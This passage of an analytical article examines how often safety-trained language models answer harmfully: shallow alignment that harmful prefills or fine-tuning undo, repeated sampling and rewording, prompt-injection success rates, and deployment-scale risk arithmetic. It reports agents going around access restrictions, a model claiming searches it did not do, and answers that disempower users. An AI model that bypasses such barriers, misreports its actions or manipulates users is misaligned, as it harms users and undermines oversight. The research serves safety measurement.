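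Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unintentional Unalignment* that this can undo safety training. In a simple test, they trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". When they used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

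They traced the problem to pairs whose two answers have similar internal representations in the model. Removing those pairs prevented the drop in refusals, and worked better than adding a supervised loss on the preferred answers. So the problem is avoidable, but making a dataset's rejected answers less likely doesn't guarantee a lower probability of harmful answers overall.

### Training that changes only the first few tokens

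When safety training makes harmful answers rare, it often does so by changing how answers begin. Qi, Panda and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). They paired each of 330 harmful requests with a harmful answer. At every position in the answer, they gave the text so far to a base model and its safety-trained version, and measured the KL divergence between the models' next-token probabilities. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

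These models had learned to open their answers with stock phrases. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the harmful requests. Starting an answer with such a phrase made even the base models mostly safe. The Llama base model normally gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its answers started with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the Gemma base model, the same phrase cut the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%.

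The reverse also held. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful answers in the ordinary test, but when an answer already contained five tokens of harmful text, it continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases. With 40 such tokens, the rate was 57.0%. If a harmful answer needs a bad opening, its probability is

H = P(bad opening) × P(harm | bad opening)

Shallow safety training makes a bad opening very unlikely but leaves a high probability that the answer will be harmful if one occurs. Random sampling will still occasionally produce a bad opening, and the model will then often continue much as its base model would. Qi and colleagues suggest this is why drawing many answers with varied sampling settings can produce harmful ones.

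"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" finds that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, and attributes this partly to the training data. People writing example refusals don't normally start with harmful text and then change course. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely samples a harmful opening, so it gets little practice at recovering from one.

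The researchers' proposed fix trains the model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. They wrote 256 training examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse immediately, and half the time to refuse after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary instructions to keep the model useful.

| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before | After |
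|---|---|---|
| Harmful continuations after 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful continuations after 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Success of varied sampling settings in producing harm | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Win rate on a test of general usefulness | 51.8% | 49.5% |

If bad openings arise by chance once in 100,000 answers and behave like the five-token ones in the test, the fix would lower the probability of a harmful answer from about 4.2 to 0.28 in a million. That is a 15-fold reduction for a small loss of usefulness, but the probability remains above zero.

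Qi and colleagues also found that later fine-tuning easily undoes shallow training. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. When they strongly limited changes to the probabilities of the first five tokens, the rate rose only to 4.6%. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) builds on this by identifying and constraining the tokens that a model's refusals depend on most.

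### Why training stays shallow, and whether it has to

Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern and tried to explain it. In *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, Young (2026) proved that, in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the training signal at each position depends on how much the choice of token there changes the answer's expected harm, given the tokens so far. If the first five tokens settle whether an answer will be harmful, later tokens can't change that and receive no signal. Young concluded that shallow training is optimal under the usual objective, so better optimisation would not deepen it.

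The exact result holds only if the early tokens fully determine whether an answer is harmful, and the success of recovery training shows that they need not. But Young's calculation averages over answers that the model itself produces. If only one answer in 100,000 has a bad opening, whatever the model could learn about recovering from it adds very little to that average, so the sampling problem also applies at the level of tokens.

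Young proposes penalizing a model for failing to return to a refusal, with the penalty averaged over harmful openings that developers supply. This gives a theoretical basis for Qi and colleagues' recovery examples. At positions where harm is already determined, the best response has the same form as the KL optimum, with the odds of recovery multiplied by a factor exponential in the penalty. If the base model would begin to recover at some position 1% of the time, a penalty of 5 would raise that to about 60%.

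*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that covers supervised training and DPO. Once a refusal has started, the base model already predicts the rest of it well, so training on the later tokens changes the model little. The proof assumes that these predictions become almost certain. In the paper's measurements, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but only to around 0.5, so later tokens should still provide a training signal, though a weaker one.

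Researchers also found a gap in the recovery fix. They continued training Llama-2-7B-Chat in three ways, then placed 25 tokens of harmful text either at the start of an answer or at a random point in a refusal.

| Further training | Harmful continuations, text at the start | Harmful continuations, text at a random point |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 76.6% |
| Recovery from harmful openings | 3.8% | 18.4% |
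| Recovery from random points | 6.5% | 2.7% |

Each kind of recovery training worked best on the situation it covered. A long refusal before the harmful text didn't reliably keep the model safe, so the number of tokens that training changes doesn't fully measure how well a model can recover.

The training method also affects how far into an answer safety training has an effect. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly DPO suppressed each token of rejected answers. Across three models, ordinary DPO produced an average suppression of 3.3 at positions 20 to 100, and dividing the training into stages raised this to 9.0.

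A model can also retain information about harm that its next-token probabilities don't reflect. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models refused more strongly when the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn were inserted partway through a harmful answer. The model's internal state at those tokens clearly separated harmful from harmless text, and the separation grew stronger as the answer went on.

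*ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats shallow training as the norm in current models, but trains a model to assess a conversation before answering. The effect of safety training was then spread across the assessment and peaked near the decision, instead of being concentrated in the first few tokens. Overwriting that decision could make the reply either safer or less safe, so a rare wrong decision can still lead to a harmful answer.

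## How often do safety-trained models answer harmfully when asked repeatedly?

Angell and colleagues gave five safety-trained open models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that models should refuse. The requests were in plain wording, with no jailbreak. Each model answered every request 10,000 times at a temperature of 1 and once with greedy decoding. The researchers counted an answer as harmful if a judge scored it at 0.75 or higher.

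| Model | Prompts with a harmful greedy answer | Prompts with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, greedy decoding gave harmful answers to 5 of the 313 prompts, while repeated sampling gave at least one harmful answer to about 232. Olmo-3-7B had the lowest figures, with 1 prompt under greedy decoding and 56 under repeated sampling.

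The researchers print two of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to a request about forging identity documents. One begins "I can't provide", refuses, and scores 0. The other begins "I can provide", warns that forgery is illegal, then gives general steps, and scores 0.75. The answers first differ at the second word, as one would expect if safety training mainly affects how answers begin.

The right-hand column gives a share of prompts, which is very different from a share of answers. If a prompt has harm probability H, the chance of at least one harmful answer in k samples is

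1 − (1 − H)ᵏ

With 10,000 samples, the chance of seeing at least one harmful answer to a prompt is 95% if H is 3 in 10,000, 63% if H is 1 in 10,000, and 10% if H is 1 in 100,000. The column is therefore roughly the share of prompts with a harm probability above 1 in 10,000. Llama-3.1-8B's figure would still be 74.0% if each affected prompt had produced just one harmful answer, and then only 0.0074% of all its answers would have been harmful.

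Asking repeatedly also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would put about 63% of prompts in the right-hand column even if the model never answered harmfully. The judge can't have made mistakes at that rate on all five models, because it flagged fewer than a fifth of Olmo-3-7B's prompts, but its error rate may still have been higher for some models than for others.

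### Why the safety ranking can change

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B give harmful answers to the same share of prompts under greedy decoding. With repeated sampling, Llama at first gives harmful answers to fewer prompts than Qwen, but the order reverses after about 1,000 samples per prompt. On a subset of 100 prompts with 100 samples each, Llama gave harmful answers to 11% of prompts and Qwen to 17%. On the full set with 10,000 samples per prompt, Llama gave harmful answers to 74.0% and Qwen to 63.9%.

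This can happen because models spread their risk over prompts differently. Suppose model A has a 1% chance of answering harmfully on 10% of the prompts, and model B has a 0.03% chance on 80% of them. Both have almost no chance of doing so on the rest. The table gives the share of prompts that would produce at least one harmful answer.

| Samples per prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.02% |
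| 100 | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 10.0% | 20.7% |
| 10,000 | 10.0% | 76.0% |

Judged by the share of prompts with at least one harmful answer, Model A looks worse than Model B up to 100 samples and much better after 1,000. Yet if all the prompts are equally common, A produces about four times as many harmful answers as B at any number of samples, because its average harm probability is 0.1% against 0.024%. These averages are the right comparison for estimating how many harmful answers to expect. The share of prompts is more useful for judging what a persistent user could obtain, if the number of samples is close to the number of attempts that user would make.

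*An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) found that much of the rise in measured harm came from increasing a small number of samples to a moderate one, with diminishing returns after that. Prompts like model A's would produce this pattern. But diminishing returns are weak evidence that little risk remains, because prompts with much lower harm probabilities would rarely produce a harmful answer in that many samples.

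### Rewording the request

Rewording a request can affect the chance of getting a harmful answer as much as drawing thousands of extra samples. Angell and colleagues estimated harm probabilities for the 25 rewrites that Grok-3 had produced of each request. This covered 309 of the 313 requests, because Grok-3 refused to rewrite four about biological threats. They used importance sampling, which draws answers from a model altered to give harmful answers more often and then corrects for the alteration. Rewording often shifted the harm probability by several orders of magnitude.

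One request asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was 1.4 in 10 million with the original wording and 1.4 in 1,000 with the worst rewrite, a 10,000-fold difference. For Phi-4, it rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from zero to 14%, though the zero means only that the sample contained no harmful answers. The rewrite that reached 14% used a blunter verb and left out the word "I", but was no cleverer than the original.

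To check the estimates, the researchers took 100 requests and sampled 100 answers from each model, both for the original wording and for the rewrite with the highest estimate.

| Model | Original wording: requests with a harmful answer | Worst rewrite: requests with a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

When Llama-3.1-8B answered the worst rewrite 100 times, it gave harmful answers for almost as large a share of requests as when it answered the original wording 10,000 times in the full set. This is stronger evidence than the estimates alone because it counts the models' actual harmful answers.

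Some rewrites changed the request slightly. One original described disputing a card payment to "trick" a shop into giving a refund, and the rewrite left out "trick", so a model might reasonably treat the milder version differently. The result for the worst of 25 rewrites is also weak evidence of how a model would respond to a typical user's wording, although a service with many users will receive many different wordings.

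### Random seeds and temperature

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) drew fewer answers per prompt but varied the sampling settings. The study tested four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A seed is the number that starts the random number generator, so a new seed gives a new draw. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label over the 20 answers. The next table gives the share of requests whose label changed between seeds at a fixed temperature.

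| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

The first row should be zero in theory, because a temperature of 0 means greedy decoding, which doesn't use the seed. In practice, graphics processors can round the same calculation slightly differently from one run to the next, and even a tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. Llama 3.1 8B gave identical text for all five seeds on 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B on only 17.6%. Some label changes also came from the judge, which sometimes labelled identical answers differently.

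Many of the changes were between a refusal and a hedged answer. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average share of requests whose label changed across the 20 answers fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Requests for copyrighted text were the least stable, and it is debatable whether complying with them does any harm. Of the 112 such requests, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers shared a label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable.

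A higher temperature makes answers more varied, but not always more harmful. Full compliance with harmful requests was rarest at a temperature of 1, at 3.0% of answers, possibly because the text was less coherent. Broadwater (2026) sampled up to 100 answers to each of about 90 prompts in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*. Three of the four models had fairly stable failure rates between temperatures of 0 and 0.8, while the rate for the fourth, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, fell from about 8% to 3%. But failures included gibberish, which made up most of GPT-OSS-20B's failures at a temperature of 0, so the fall may mostly reflect fewer garbled answers.

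The definition of failure also affected Broadwater's comparison between models. At a temperature of 0, Gemma 3N gave harmful answers 5.4% of the time and GPT-OSS-20B 1.3%, a ratio of about 4. The ratio rose to about 11 when other non-refusals also counted as failures, and fell to 2.5 when gibberish was included too.

For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that a single answer matched the majority label of five seeds 98.7% of the time under greedy decoding and 90.3% of the time at a temperature of 1. Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt when sampling is random. This is reasonable for learning what a model usually does, but a majority label omits rare harmful answers by design. If one of five answers complies and the rest refuse, the majority label is "refusal", and a test that produces only refusals counts as correct. If the probability of a harmful answer is 1 in 10,000, three samples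 would include one only 0.03% of the time.

Tests that sample only one answer per request can miss harmful answers. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 harmful requests in their original wording. They used a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. With one answer per request, they found no harm by any of their three judging methods. With 100 answers per request, they found harm for 50% of requests using a Qwen3 model as judge, and for 100% using keyword matching. The 100% is certainly too high, because keyword matching counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as harmful, and some of the answers were incoherent or off topic. The 50% is more credible, though it depends on a model's judgement.

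### The case for judging the whole distribution

Yan Scholten, Stephan Günnemann and Leo Schwinn argue in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* that tests should evaluate a model's distribution of answers rather than its single most likely ("greedy") answer, because users mostly receive sampled answers. They show that two models with the same greedy score can behave quite differently when sampled. They also tested a model trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Its greedy answers suggested that it had forgotten them, but after sampling, the researchers could not rule out a probability above 10% of leaking information from the books for 38% of their questions.

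They propose reporting an upper bound on the harm probability of each prompt. The tester draws n answers, counts the harmful ones and calculates the highest harm probability that is still reasonably compatible with the count, using a standard method called the Clopper–Pearson bound. If none of the answers is harmful, the bound has a simple form. With 95% confidence,

H ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n when n is large

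A single harmless answer therefore rules out only harm probabilities above 95%. Scholten and colleagues drew 1,024 answers per prompt, which can rule out probabilities above 0.29% if all of them are harmless. With 10,000 harmless answers, the limit falls to 0.03%.

The bound requires no assumptions about the shape of the distribution, but it covers only the exact prompt tested. A request could pass with a bound of 0.03% even though a rewritten version has a 14% probability of producing a harmful answer. Sampling many answers to one prompt therefore can't replace testing many prompts.

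### Frontier and reasoning models

The experiments above mostly used small open models, several now old, and single prompts that openly asked for harm. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published comparable figures, based on thousands of answers per prompt, for a current frontier model or a large reasoning model. Angell and colleagues left out reasoning models and longer conversations because testing them would have taken too much computation. GPT-OSS-20B reasons before answering, but 100 answers per prompt are too few to detect harmful answers that occur once in 10,000 attempts.

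Published tests of recent commercial models usually collect only a few answers per prompt. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, ran each prompt three times on seven models and found average failure rates from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58.0% for GPT-5.4. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) also collected three answers per prompt and reports how often at least one was harmful. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) found no violations by Claude Haiku 4.5 on direct harmful requests. This shows that harmful answers are uncommon on those prompts, but even 1,000 harmless answers are consistent with an average harmful-answer rate of 0.3%.

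Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports average results on a large set of harmful requests in seven languages. Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers 99.53% of the time with the claude.ai system prompt, and the same underlying model did so 94.67% of the time through the API without a system prompt. Anthropic graded strictly and switched off its additional production safeguards, so harmful answers probably reach users less often than these figures imply.

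An average like this doesn't show how the risk is spread across prompts. If the app's 0.47% rate of harmful answers came entirely from prompts that always fail, repeating the test 100 times would produce harmful answers to only 0.47% of prompts. If every prompt had a 0.47% chance of a harmful answer each time, it would produce at least one for about 38% of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

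The closest thing to per-prompt figures for recent commercial models comes from research on suicide. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* describes a 2025 study by McBain and colleagues that put 30 questions to each of three chatbots 100 times. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) used the same kind of test on newer models. It reports that, on the six questions clinicians rated most dangerous, GPT-5 answered directly an average of 0% of the time, GPT-5.2 0.17% and GPT-5.1 13.67%. If the researchers asked each question 100 times, as McBain and colleagues did, GPT-5.2's figure amounts to one direct answer in 600. GPT-5.1's came almost entirely from a single question, which it answered directly 81% of the time. GPT-5.2's direct answer thus seems to have been a rare chance event, while GPT-5.1 seems to have had a systematic fault on one prompt, although a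 direct answer is not necessarily harmful.

The result also depends on whether people use a model through an API or an app. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* compared about 15,000 API answers with as many from the corresponding apps. For the most dangerous questions, 24.8% of the API answers were direct, compared with 4.6% of the app answers. Researchers who want thousands of answers per prompt usually need an API, so they may measure a higher rate than app users encounter.

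## When does a small probability become real incidents?

The number of harmful answers that a service should expect is the sum of the harm probabilities of all the prompts it receives. For prompts with harm probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on,

expected harmful answers = Σpᵢ

Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer. If the model draws each answer independently, the chance of no harmful answers is the product of the chances that each one is harmless, so

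aggregate risk = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ) ≈ 1 − exp(−Σpᵢ)

The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. It gives an underestimate if some prompts have high harm probabilities. For a single prompt with a harm probability of 50%, it gives 39%.

By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026* says this is still the latest official figure, although ChatGPT has since passed a billion weekly users. The number is probably higher now, because OpenAI also found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. The table uses 2.5 billion prompts a day.

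| Average harm probability | Expected harmful answers a day | Chance of at least one in a day | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2,500 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a billion | 2.5 | 92% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.25 | 22% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.0025 | 0.25% | 60% |

For a large service to keep its chance of giving any harmful answers in a year below 1%, the average probability that an answer is harmful would have to be below about 1 in 90 trillion. It therefore makes more sense to ask how many harmful answers the service gives, and how bad they are, than whether it gives any.

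The expected number of harmful answers is easy to confuse with the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million prompts a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. This produces one harmful answer a day on average, and they also use 1 as the approximate aggregate risk. The approximation works only when the expected number is well below 1. Here the aggregate risk is 63%, because some days bring several harmful answers and others bring none.

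### Why an average misleads

Suppose 0.01% of prompts each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, and the rest each have a 1 in a billion chance. Out of 2.5 billion prompts a day, 250,000 are risky, and they lead to about 250 harmful answers. The other prompts together lead to about 2.5. The risky prompts therefore account for 99% of the harmful answers, although the average chance across all prompts is only about 1 in 10 million.

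A random test of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of containing none of the risky ones, because 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.905. If it contains none, the developer would estimate 2.5 harmful answers a day, which is too low by a factor of 100, even after measuring the harm probability of every test prompt perfectly. If the developer draws just one answer per prompt, the chance of seeing any harmful answer in the test is about 1 in 10,000.

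Enlarging a random test is a slow way to find harmful answers. A test needs about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including a risky one and, with one answer per prompt, about 30 million prompts for a 95% chance of producing a harmful answer. If the developer already knows of one risky prompt, about 3,000 answers to it give the same chance of producing a harmful answer. This is a good reason to build tests from prompts that have caused trouble before, although such tests can't show how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

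The average also obscures where improvements would prevent the most harm. Halving the probability of harm on risky prompts would prevent 125 harmful answers a day, compared with about one for ordinary prompts. If the share of risky prompts rose from 0.01% to 0.02%, perhaps because of a news event, the number of harmful answers would nearly double even if the model stayed the same.

### Repeated attempts and long tasks

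People who want a harmful answer can keep asking. In the example above, if everyone sent their risky prompt ten times, the service would give about 2,500 harmful answers a day instead of 250. Each person would have about a 1% chance of getting one.

Attackers also make repeated attempts against other people's AI systems. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, hoping that an AI agent, a model that uses software to carry out tasks, will follow them. OpenAI reports a test by the security company Gray Swan, based on 1,810 such attacks. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts per scenario was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

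Like Anthropic's averages over prompts, the 8.5% doesn't show how the risk is spread. If every attempt independently had about a 0.6% chance of working, an attacker making 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed in any scenario. If attacks always worked in the same 8.5% of scenarios and never in the others, extra attempts wouldn't help the attacker.

Long tasks raise the risk in a similar way, even if the user asks only once. An agent may take hundreds of steps, each of which could go wrong. If sₜ is the chance of a harmful action at step t, given that the agent has done nothing harmful so far, then over m steps

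chance of at least one harmful action = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₘ)

With 200 steps and a 1 in 100,000 chance at each, the formula gives about 0.2% per task. It is exact even when the steps depend on each other, because each sₜ is conditional on the earlier steps.

However, the steps are unlikely to be equally risky. Suppose the agent has a 1% chance of meeting a restriction during the task, such as a denied login, and then a 20% chance of going around it. That adds another 0.2% to the risk, as much as all 200 ordinary steps together. The 20% is realistic for current models. In OpenAI's test of such barriers, GPT-6 Astra tried to get past them in 19% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 64%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without the extra safeguards in its products. But the results suggest that testing how agents behave when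 something blocks them is more informative than testing more steps that go smoothly.

### Failures that arrive together

The formula for aggregate risk assumes that failures are independent once the harm probabilities are known. But those probabilities can all change at once, because millions of people use the same model and an update changes it for all of them.

Suppose that each update has a 1% chance of introducing a fault that makes one prompt in 100,000 always produce a harmful answer, and that there are otherwise no harmful answers. Averaged over many updates, this gives 250 harmful answers a day, about the same as in the example with mixed prompts. But 99 updates out of 100 would cause no harm, and the other would cause 25,000 harmful answers a day until somebody fixed the fault. Treating the failures as independent would greatly overstate the chance of any harm on a given day and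 greatly understate the chance of a lot of harm.

When failures are independent, the daily count is stable. With an average of 250, it would stay between about 220 and 280 on most days, so a sudden rise to 1,000 would almost certainly mean that the model or its users had changed. A developer can limit the damage from a bad update by releasing it to a few users first. At 1% of traffic, the fault above would cause 250 harmful answers a day while the developer looked for it.

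*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) has the best public data on how updates change these rates. It analyses about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all with "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer. Another model graded the last answer in each conversation. The table shows how many answers per 100,000 the grader marked as breaking OpenAI's rules in five of the categories.

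| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the rate for hate more than tripled, while the rate for violent wrongdoing nearly halved. A single safety score could have stayed the same despite these changes. The update also introduced a fault that Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator but behaved as if it had done a search.

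Some of the changes in the table are not due to the model. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, though the largest changes came between models. OpenAI also adjusted its system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's text) while each model was in use, which makes the causes harder to separate.

### From a harmful answer to harm

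A harmful answer does damage only if it reaches someone and that person, or an agent, acts on it. The expected harm is therefore

expected harm = Σ pᵢ × eᵢ × aᵢ × sᵢ

where eᵢ is the chance that the answer reaches the user, aᵢ is the chance that someone then acts on it, and sᵢ is the average damage if they do. Filters that block answers before the user sees them lower eᵢ.

In the made-up case of the two medicines, suppose the model tells 250 people a day that the combination is perfectly safe, one in five of them takes both, and one in 50 of those is seriously hurt. This gives one serious injury a day. All three numbers matter equally to the result, but tests of language models usually measure only the first.

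These factors tend to rise together, so multiplying their separate averages would be a mistake. A person in a suicidal crisis is more likely than most people to send a prompt on which the model may fail and to act on a bad answer. The potential harm is also worse, so a few hundred bad answers to people in that position could matter more than a million rude ones.

Some kinds of harm require much more than one harmful answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) argues that severe harm from cyberattacks or biological weapons takes a chain of successful steps, so safeguards can still stop an attacker who has completed one of them. If an attack needed five separate answers, and the attacker had one try at each with a 1% chance of success, the chance of getting all five would be 1 in 10 billion. This assumes that each try is independent, but an attacker who finds a jailbreak that works for one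 step can probably use it for the others. Even if the tries were independent, an attacker with unlimited tries at each step would need only about 500 on average to get all five answers.

When an agent can act on its own, there are hardly any steps between its output and harm. If a chatbot suggests deleting the wrong files, the user may notice the mistake in time, but an agent may have already deleted them by the time the user notices.

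### How often people have risky conversations

In deployed systems, it is easy to confuse how often users send prompts that call for special care with how often the model answers them badly. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the first rate. The last column applies its shares to 2.5 billion messages a day.

| Possible sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Messages a day |
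|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.25 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 250,000 |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 750,000 |

For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The categories overlap, so adding up the rows would count some messages twice.

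These figures describe the traffic, not the rate of harmful answers, and most of the replies may have been good. The 0.01% in the mixed-prompt example is realistic because it equals OpenAI's estimate for the share of messages with signs of psychosis or mania. A random test of 1,000 messages would probably include no such messages.

The estimates are also uncertain. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a good test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. For example, if one message in 10,000 shows real signs of psychosis, and a classifier catches 99% of those but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, about 10 of every 11 flagged messages will be false alarms. OpenAI also warns that small differences in method can change its figures significantly.

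OpenAI reported progress on the second rate in relative terms. It estimated that its latest update cut the rate of answers falling short of its standards by 65% for mental health and about 80% for emotional reliance, and that recent changes cut it by 65% for suicide and self-harm. We can't turn these reductions into numbers of bad answers without the starting rates.

OpenAI also tested the updated model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and found that it met the standards 91% of the time. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to cause failures, and it states that the error rates don't represent average traffic. We therefore can't apply the 9% failure rate to 1.25 million messages and conclude that ChatGPT gives over 100,000 bad answers about suicide every day.

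Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated system to rate 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot Claude on Claude.ai for "disempowerment potential", meaning the potential to distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. The study rated users' vulnerability separately, and about 1 in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Severe potential for distorting beliefs appeared in 1 in 1,300 conversations, and severe potential for distorting actions in 1 in 6,000, according to BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*.

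These rates are for whole conversations, some of which contained over 100 exchanges, so they can't be compared directly with rates per answer. They also measure potential for harm, because the researchers usually couldn't see what users did afterwards. They could see that some users sent messages Claude had drafted and later regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me", and that others acted on conspiracy theories Claude had endorsed. Signs of vulnerability mostly went with higher rates of both potential and actual disempowerment, as one would expect if the factors in the harm formula rise together.

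Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that relied on complaints to find such conversations would therefore miss many of them, and training a model on these ratings could make the behaviour more common. In a separate test, a model that Anthropic had trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score. This looks more like the reward errors described earlier than probability left over from pretraining.

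Among conversations that users chose to rate, the share with moderate or severe potential seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why. The mix of people giving feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust the model more.

### How often deployed models answer badly

Williams and colleagues measured the second rate directly. For GPT-5.4, the grader marked 3.7 answers per 100,000 as unsafe on self-harm and 5.2 as reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. It marked 32.1 as encouraging unhealthy dependence on the model and 110.2 as containing sexual content that OpenAI doesn't allow. If the self-harm rate applied to all 2.5 billion daily messages, there would be about 92,500 unsafe answers a day.

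That total is only a rough guide, since the study covers only part of ChatGPT's traffic. It leaves out the non-Thinking models, business accounts, conversations with attached files, users who don't let OpenAI train on their data, and Temporary Chats, which people might well choose for sensitive subjects. The total could also include grader errors. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 50,000, that would account for 2 of the 3.7 self-harm cases per 100,000.

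Dividing the rate of bad answers by the rate of risky messages does not reliably give the chance of a bad answer in a risky conversation. For self-harm, 3.7 bad answers per 100,000 divided by 50 risky messages per 100,000 gives about 7%. For delusions and mania, 5.2 divided by 10 gives 52%, which is hard to believe because OpenAI's updated model failed only 8% of the time on mental health conversations that OpenAI had chosen for their difficulty. The two rates come from sources that evidently count different things, so the 7% for self-harm is no more trustworthy than the 52%. The sources cover different models and periods, and the grader's category may include beliefs that OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania does not.

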